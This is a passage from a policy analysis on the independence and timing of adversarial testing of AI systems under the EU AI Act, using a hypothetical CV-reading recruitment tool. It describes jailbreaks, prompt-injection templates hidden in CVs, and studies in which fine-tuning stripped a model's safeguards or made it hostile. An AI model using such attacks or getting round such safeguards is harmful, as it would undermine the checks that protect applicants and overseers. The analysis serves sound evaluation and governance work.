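The suggested specification for the CV reader relies on an outside tester, but Article 43 of the AI Act lets the company that sells recruitment software check it alone. A company that would lose sales by finding a weakness may not search very hard. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, criticised this practice at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, saying that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

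Hiring an outsider solves only part of the problem, because the company may still choose and pay the tester, decide what the tester can see and keep the findings to itself.

| Case | Who picks and pays the tester | Who decides what the tester sees | Who can hold back the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15, recruitment software | The provider, which may use its own staff | The provider | The provider, except from authorities |
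| Re-attack of twelve defences | The researchers chose the task; presumably their employers paid | The researchers, who used published work | Not the defences' developers |
| Article 55 and the Code of Practice | The provider, or the Commission for its own tests | The provider, but the Commission can demand access | The provider, except from the AI Office |
| UK institute | The British government | The AI company, by agreement | The institute and the government |
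| US center | The US government | The AI company, by agreement | The administration |
| Common Criteria | The developer | The developer, within a standard method | Not the certificate, which ENISA publishes under the EU scheme |
| DORA tests | The financial firm, but the authority can object | The firm and an outside intelligence provider | The firm and the authority |

The public headings of the draft standard prEN 18282 don't show who may carry out its tests. The two government institutes don't depend on the companies for money, but need their consent to test.

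### Four meanings of independence

People who call a tester independent may mean that the tester has outside funding, chooses the methods, has more access to the system than the public does, or is free to publish. A university researcher who attacks a public chatbot meets all of these conditions except access, while an employee on a company's own red team has access but may meet few of the others.

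*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks auditors by financial independence. Companies that review their own work rank lowest. Testers whom a third party appoints and pays, and who have enforceable rights of access, rank highest. Most outside audits of algorithms fall in between because the company under review pays for them.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a fee that doesn't depend on the result isn't enough to keep a tester independent, because the tester may still hope for more work. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their firm's annual fees. The Code of Practice gives no such figure. Because there are so few leading AI developers, almost any of them could provide more than 15% of a specialist testing firm's annual fees.

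A tester who can't choose the method may carry out a weak test in good faith. Even testers who choose their own methods may not control the conclusions. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, Google DeepMind lets its outside testers choose their methods, but its own experts then rate the harm and write the reports.

Freedom to publish matters even if every tester is honest and competent. Suppose a company hires five testers, each with a 60% chance of finding a serious weakness. The chance that at least one finds none is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. If the company can choose which report to publish, it will nearly always have a clean one to publish. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators publish as much as possible by default, so that readers can judge a test's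 limits and others can repeat it where feasible. An employer buying a CV reader would also need to know how many tests the provider had commissioned.

### What AI companies allow

The Future of Life Institute compared the outside testing of eight companies' models from 2025, partly by asking the companies. The table adds a figure for Anthropic from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

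| Company and model | Outside testers | Longest access before release | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK institute and Apollo Research | About a week | After company review, possibly with cuts |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Two to three weeks | Free for tests of the released model; earlier findings need approval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Three to five weeks | Not stated |
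| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | More than five weeks | After company review, possibly with cuts |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | An academy under a Chinese ministry | Not stated | Free after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | Not stated | Not stated |

The longest access went to testers whom the companies don't name, so outsiders can't judge how well those testers used it. OpenAI's list of testers is the most informative, but it includes Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. OpenAI also has the final say on which findings appear in its system cards.

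Anthropic's and OpenAI's testers got less than the 20 business days, or four weeks, that the Code of Practice suggests. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. An adaptive attack depends on that kind of work. But longer tests tie up the company's staff and may delay a release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the tester's version is out of date.

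The depth of access also matters. With "black-box" access, a tester can only send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds things like the probabilities behind each word, the filters' responses and the chance to train the model further. "White-box" access includes all the model's internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues conclude that deeper access reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks. They reviewed other research and did not measure how many dangers testers miss at each level. An attack with shallow access can show that a defence is weak, as it did with MELON, but if the attack fails, that is much poorer evidence that the defence is strong.

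Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to tell readers how far they can trust an audit:

- Level 1 takes from a few weeks to a few months. Auditors study one system, mostly through black-box access, and carry out limited red-teaming.
- Level 2 takes months at least. Auditors get grey-box access, internal documents and interviews with staff, attack the system extensively, and check that the model they tested is the one the company sells.
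- Level 3 is a commitment of several years, with white-box access and the authority to examine anything of concern.
- Level 4 is continuous checking that could detect a company actively trying to deceive its auditors.

They recommend level 1 as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They considered the two highest levels infeasible in January 2026. A level indicates how confident the auditor is, so an auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

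The levels would stop a company from presenting a one-week test as a thorough audit. But they don't include an attack budget, so two level 2 audits could involve very different amounts of attack effort. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI and would gain business from the proposal. The argument may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a reason to look for evidence from a field where somebody has tried changing how auditors work.

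### The auditors of Gujarat

The best causal evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial run with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year and measure emissions. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

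The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

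Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, mostly by a narrow margin. When the colleges took their own readings, 59% of plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, which suggests that the incentives, rather than better auditors, made the difference.

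Plants under the new system cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Part of that difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all the improvement, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the worst offenders. Honest reports therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

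The trial was too small to test each change separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and checkers might collude over a longer period.

The comparison with AI is limited because two competent attackers may get different results from the same system, whereas two competent people measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. If each attacker has an independent 50% chance of finding a weakness, only one of them will find it in half of all cases. A bonus for matching the repeat check would then largely reward luck.

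Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which whoever commissions an inspection secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. This is hard to do with a factory but easy with software. An authority could give testers a copy of the CV reader with a planted weakness and see who finds it. The planted weakness would have to be about as hard to find as real ones, or testers would learn to look only for easy faults.

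### The case for internal testers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside tests should complement internal ones, not replace them, because internal teams know their systems and how they built them. Staff can also attack a model throughout its development, when flaws are easier to fix, and the company has to share fewer secrets. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5, but they finished testing only after the company had begun using the model widely in-house.

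However, knowing the system isn't enough. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, even though the developers knew their own systems. Those developers may have lacked skill or motivation, or been too attached to their own ideas. An outsider brings other methods, as the Frontier Model Forum itself points out.

Internal and outside testing are easy to combine, as DORA does for some financial firms. The internal team can start attacking early and repeat its attacks often, then give the outside team its documentation and a list of known weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum recommends such a list so that outsiders don't waste time rediscovering them.

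A good reason to delay handing over the list is that, if the teams first work separately, the overlap between their findings helps to estimate how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose the internal team finds 20 weaknesses and the outside team finds 15, including 10 that the internal team also found. The internal team has then found two thirds of the outside team's weaknesses. If it has also found two thirds of all the weaknesses, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain.

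This estimate is too optimistic if both teams tend to miss the same faults, for example because they generate attacks with the same AI model. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* treats this as a separate kind of dependence. If each team misses a given fault 10% of the time, both miss it 1% of the time when their misses are independent, but 5.5% of the time when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. An outside team should therefore use at least one attacking model from a different family than the other team's.

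### Too few testers and too little protection

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time for specialised organisations that test the safety of the most advanced AI. They suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, and letting recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical tasks but not lead audits. Public contests can bring in more people, but contestants choose what to attack and when to stop, so a contest can't easily guarantee a set amount of effort.

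The severity of the shortage depends on how much work each test takes. If 1,000 products a year needed the invented test for the CV reader, which takes two people 40 hours each, the work would occupy about 50 people full-time. If each test took three people 12 weeks, as one for a bank might, the work would occupy about 800.

Outside testing also creates security risks. A tester given a model without safeguards could misuse it, and leaked notes on how to beat a filter would help criminals. A tester who works for several developers might carry one company's ideas to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, work on company premises and access only to what each person needs. These risks are smaller for the CV reader, and the tester can use invented applicants to avoid seeing personal data.

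The company can also cheat by watching the test and blocking the testers' exact templates without fixing the underlying weakness. Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that they don't log testers' requests, while OpenAI offers testing without logging on request where technically possible.

Researchers who test without an invitation may fall outside the Code of Practice's protection for evaluators, so a company could close their accounts or threaten to sue them for breaking its terms of use. But some tests work only without an invitation, because a tester with a special account can't find out how quickly the company would notice and stop a stranger.

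Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbour" against both lawsuits and account closures. It would cover people who test in good faith, disclose weaknesses responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Companies could promise this protection without waiting for legislation. Invited auditors may also need some protection, because a company could sue over an unfavourable report, and that risk might lead a small auditor to refuse the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving auditors so much protection that neither the developer nor the auditor would be liable for harm.

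The maker of recruitment software would have to provide a test account, preferably one that any qualified researcher could open without saying what they planned to try. A promise from the maker wouldn't be enough, because a researcher who sent fake CVs to a real employer would deceive that employer and might displace honest applicants.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | Main difficulty for AI |
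|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Companies choosing a lenient tester | It needs a large pool of testers, and each must learn an unfamiliar system |
| Pooled fees | Companies rewarding a lenient tester | The companies that pay into the fund may influence it |
| Rotation | Testers growing too close to a company | The company can still choose the next tester |
| Public testers | Dependence on companies' money | Staff are scarce and governments may interfere |
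| Repeat checks on a sample | Careless or false reports | Checkers need as much skill as the testers |

Rotation is probably the weakest of these on its own. Gujarat already barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, but false reports were still common. A plant that had to change its auditor could hire another lenient one.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million for a large company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the testers. They also want a protected channel through which testers can report interference. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money, so the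 companies would need to have no say in which testers the fund hired.

Public testers have a strong record: the UK institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. But Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and one institution would otherwise hold a lot of power. The US administration's interference with the work of both government institutes in 2026 supports the concern about power.

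Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes they tested reinforce one another. Repeat checks do little if a plant can still choose an auditor known to be lenient, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the work. Their trial couldn't separate the effects of these changes, so they present this as economic reasoning, but it also applies to the choices an AI regulator faces.

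Together, these measures look affordable for recruitment software. An authority could keep a list of qualified testers, assign them at random and charge each provider a flat fee. At the invented costs for the CV reader, a test would cost about €13,500, and repeating one in five tests would add an average of €2,700 per product. A tester with 15 assignments a year would have a 96% chance of at least one repeat check, but a tester with three would have only a 49% chance, so the authority might have to check small firms more often.

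The package suits the leading AI developers less well. Only a handful of organisations can test their models thoroughly, so there are few to assign at random, and a new tester might spend most of a short test learning the system. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to get to know a client. An authority could assign a tester for two or three years, pay it from a common fund and have a public institute independently attack a sample of the same models.

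## When a system should be tested again

A test result applies to one version of a product and to the attacks the tester knew or could invent at the time. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover later changes to the product in some detail, but barely cover changes in what attackers can do.

### Changes to the product

The Act's main trigger for reassessment is a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system goes on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. Article 43 then requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current user will keep using the system.

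The maker of the CV reader would carry out this assessment itself, as it did the first one, and might not have to repeat everything. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law, lets manufacturers skip tests of anything the change doesn't affect. But it is hard to know in advance what a change to a language model will affect. Even cutting reasoning time, which is only a change of settings, made attacks far more successful in Mu and colleagues' experiments.

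Schnurr uses recruitment software to show where the definition is unclear. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be substantial, but finds four smaller ones harder to classify:

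- HR uses the system for every job the retailer advertises.
- HR retrains it on the last 12 months of applications.
- HR adjusts the scoring and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version.

Lowering the cut-off can help an attacker a lot, even though it leaves the model unchanged. A hidden instruction that used to lift a candidate to just below the cut-off now gets them onto the shortlist. If the change counts as substantial, the retailer takes on the provider's duties, as the European Commission warns in its draft guidelines on classification.

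Providers can avoid a new assessment by planning changes in advance. Article 43(4) makes this explicit for systems that keep learning after sale, whose changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and documented them. This gives providers a reason to describe their plans as broadly as possible. A plan to "move to newer models as they appear" shouldn't be enough, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A better plan would state which tests each new model has to pass.

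The AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to Schnurr. The nearest existing guidance concerns the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines the term in much the same way. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced this non-binding guidance on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, one test in the guidance is whether a software update introduces new threat vectors or enables new attack scenarios. That test would suit Article 15 well. If the CV reader began to read applicants' personal websites, for example, attackers would have a new place to hide text, even if honest candidates' ratings stayed the same.

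### A new attack on an unchanged product

Suppose somebody publishes a template that gets almost any CV shortlisted. The product has not changed, so there is no substantial modification, but several other provisions could apply.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its system's performance after sale, from customers or other sources, and to evaluate whether the system still complies. A published attack could be relevant data, but the article doesn't explicitly require the provider to try it on the system. Ordinary performance data may reveal little, because a successful attacker looks like a strong candidate. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists this monitoring duty as applying to many AI systems in Annex I products since 2 August 2026. Article 15 won't apply to those systems for another two years, so until then their providers have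 no Article 15 requirements to check them against.

Article 20 requires a provider to take immediate corrective action if it considers, or "has reason to consider", that its system doesn't comply. The provider may have to repair the system, disable it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. The quoted words mean that a provider can't always avoid this duty by refusing to investigate. An attack template that works on a rival product with the same underlying model is arguably reason enough. But Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, so the provider could reply that one template doesn't make its product non-compliant. Without a new test, neither the provider nor an authority would know how often the template works on that product.

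The Act's rules on testing don't specify when a system must be tested again. Article 9 requires tests during development, as appropriate, and always before the system goes on the market. Article 17 requires providers to state in their quality management system how often they test, including after development, but lets them choose the frequency.

So the provider must monitor the system and act on a failure it has reason to suspect, but none of these provisions clearly requires it to repeat adversarial testing on an unchanged product. The European Union came closer to such a duty in the Digital Omnibus, which banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems made for other purposes if they could foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. According to the preamble, providers should take reasonable corrective measures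 when someone observes or reports a way around those safeguards. Article 15 has no equivalent for a reported prompt injection.

Fixing a product can also create more legal work than leaving it alone. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, even a security update may count as a substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act guidance. If the AI Office took the same view, a provider that installed a strict new filter might need a new assessment, while a competitor that argued its product was already good enough would not.

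### Five kinds of trigger

Re-testing triggers fall into five kinds: a changed model, a changed surrounding system, a new attack, wider use or access, and elapsed time.

| Case | Changed model | Changed surrounding system | New attack | Wider use or access | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | If unplanned and it affects compliance | If unplanned and it affects compliance | No clear duty to test | If the intended purpose changes | Only for certificates from notified bodies, after four or five years |
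| Draft standard prEN 18282 | Probably, under clause 11.2 | Probably, under clause 11.2 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Code of Practice | If it undermines the safety case | If it undermines the safety case | If it undermines the safety case | If it undermines the safety case | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| UK and US institutes | By agreement, usually before release | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | None |
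| EU Common Criteria certificates | Major changes | Major changes | Review, and re-assessment on request | The certificate covers only the stated use | Usually five years at most |
| DORA tests | At the authority's discretion | At the authority's discretion | At the authority's discretion | At the authority's discretion | At least every three years |

The re-attack of the twelve defences was a research project and obliged nobody to test again.

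A change in the surrounding system can be hard to notice because it may happen in another company's product. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor improves its estimates with a planned update, which probably isn't a substantial modification. The alarm system now receives inputs outside the range its vendor tested, and may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The CV reader has the same problem if another company supplies the program that extracts text from documents. A new version might pass on text that the old one dropped, including text that applicants have hidden.

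When a system becomes more widely used, the provider can sometimes recalculate the expected number of undeserved places from the old result instead of running a new attack. It may find that a pass mark it met last year is now too lenient. Attackers also have reason to put more effort into a more widely used product, so the attack budget from the old test may now be too small.

### How quickly results go out of date

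Replacing a system's model can make the system more or less resistant to attack. Old attacks may work less often on the new model, as they did on Gemini 3 Pro in Dziemian and colleagues' study, but the improvement may not last once attackers write new ones.

Further training can make a model less safe. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write program code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Both models are now old, and neither study was about CVs. Still, a provider that fine-tunes a model on past hiring decisions has good reason to test it again, even if the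 data is harmless.

An unchanged product can also lose its resistance as better attackers become available or people copy published attacks. Copying can happen quickly. For ordinary software flaws that attackers exploited, Google's security company Mandiant found that the average time between a patch's release and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Copying a text template takes less skill than exploiting a software flaw, so the delay could be even shorter for a CV reader. Companies don't always react in time. For example, the UK institute's 10-minute jailbreak relied on a publicly known weakness.

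A simple model shows what this means for a fixed testing schedule. Suppose that new templates that beat the product appear at random, twice a year on average, and that each test finds any such template and the provider repairs the weakness at once. If λ is the number of templates a year and T is the time between tests in years, the product is vulnerable for this share of the time:

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

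The product is vulnerable 8% of the time with a test every month, 21% with one every three months, 57% with one every year, and 83% with a three-year cycle like DORA's. These figures use an invented rate of two new working templates a year, and real tests miss some vulnerabilities. But unless working templates are very rare, a yearly test can't protect the product by itself. A full adaptive test every month would be far too expensive for most providers.

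### When the supplier changes the model

The maker of the CV reader might not control when its model changes. Schnurr regards the legal result as open if the supplier replaces the model. The result depends partly on whether the initial conformity assessment anticipated such an update.

It is also unclear who would have to do the new assessment. Under Article 25, any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and a literal reading could include the model's supplier. A supplier with thousands of business customers could hardly assess all their products, and may not know that some of them are high-risk. Holding the maker of the CV reader responsible is more reasonable, since it chose to build its product on a model that someone else can change. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle this.

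The maker can't re-test after a change it doesn't know about. According to Schnurr, the Act largely doesn't specify how companies in the supply chain should tell one another about modifications. The written agreement that the Act requires between the two companies could oblige the supplier to announce changes to the model, its filters and its default settings, and to keep the old version available for, say, 60 days. The maker could then attack the new version before any applicant's CV reaches it. A small company may not get these terms, so it also needs a way to detect unannounced changes.

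### A cheap test and a full test

These problems suggest two levels of testing. A fixed set of attacks that needs few resources would run often and automatically, and a full adaptive test would follow only when something crosses a stated threshold. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, has already published an example of this approach for the most advanced AI developers. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might follow the Code of Practice. The imaginary developer runs lighter tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model doubles, after each later phase of training, and before it gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it. It carries out the full risk assessment before release and after any material change.

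METR doesn't present the document as its own recommendation, and the scheme has a weakness. All the triggers for the lighter tests concern what the developer does or what the model can do, and none concerns what attackers have learned. A version for the CV reader, with invented thresholds, could cover all five kinds:

| Trigger | Cheap fixed suite | Full adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model | After every change, including changes of settings | After a new base model, further training or a cut in reasoning time |
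| Changed surrounding system | After every change | If the provider removes a defence or lets in text from a new source |
| New attack | Add the attack to the suite | If the attack works after a tester has spent a day adapting it |
| Wider use or access | Recalculate the expected number of successes | If the number of applicants grows tenfold, or the software gains a power such as sending email |
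| Elapsed time | Every week, to catch unannounced changes | Twelve months after the last full test |

A bad result on the fixed suite would also lead to a full test. If another trigger requires a full test, the provider would still need one even after a good result on the suite.

The suite might consist of 500 CVs with known attacks and 200 honest ones, which are there to check that a new filter isn't rejecting suitable candidates. At two cents per CV, one run costs €14. If the provider ran the suite every week and also for each of about 50 changes a year, it would pay roughly €1,400 a year.

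### False alarms and small companies

A language model's answers vary, so some runs will look worse by chance. Suppose each of the 500 attacks has a 2% chance of success, which gives ten successes on average. If 16 or more successes trigger an alarm, about 4.7% of runs will trigger a false one. If a provider made 100 runs a year and each false alarm led to a full test at the €13,500 estimated earlier, it would waste about €63,000 a year.

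Raising the threshold to 19 successes cuts false alarms to about two every three years. But if a change has doubled the attack success rate to 4%, a single run would reach that threshold only 62% of the time, compared with 85% for a threshold of 16. Keeping the threshold at 16 and repeating the run after an alarm works better. If both runs have to reach 16, there are about two false alarms in ten years, and the provider detects a doubling 72% of the time. The repeat costs only a few euros. In practice, some attacks in the suite would nearly always work and others never would, which makes chance variation smaller and false alarms even rarer.

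For a small company, the full tests are the main expense. If its supplier replaces the model twice a year, the company needs a full test each time but can skip the yearly one. The two full tests, the cheap runs and the occasional false alarm would cost about €31,000 a year. A company with three employees might not be able to afford that. It could choose a supplier that keeps each version available for longer, or the testers could start from their notes and best templates from last time, though they should also try new attacks.

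The provider could also train its product on the suite, and testing with the suite would then miss real deterioration. An outside tester could prevent this by keeping part of the suite secret and replacing some of the attacks after each full test.

### Avoided and divided updates

If a system is tested again only when it changes, a provider can save money by leaving it unchanged. Schnurr warns that a broad definition of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their systems, and wants it to exclude routine updates. When attackers adapt, an old, unrepaired system may be more dangerous than an updated one. The AI Act's exemption for older systems adds to the incentive to leave them alone, because a system loses the exemption if its design changes significantly.

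A yearly full test weakens this incentive, because the provider must pay for the test whether or not it updates the product. For urgent repairs, the provider should be able to install a new filter on the day it learns of an attack, run the cheap suite at once and arrange any full test within, say, 30 days. Otherwise applicants could keep using a known template while the provider waited for a tester.

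A provider might also split a large update into small ones that each seem harmless. Six updates that each add half a percentage point would raise an attack success rate from 2% to 5%, though no single update would stand out. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, though this would mean more work for providers. The EU's rules for Common Criteria certificates likewise let several minor changes count as a major one.

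The two-level scheme can catch most of this without a separate check if the provider always compares a new version with the last one that passed a full test, rather than with last week's version. In the example, the expected number of successes in the suite then rises from 10 to 25, past the threshold of 16, however many steps the provider takes. The provider would have to keep a dated list of its changes and of every run of the suite, so that an authority could check that it hadn't changed the baseline without saying so.
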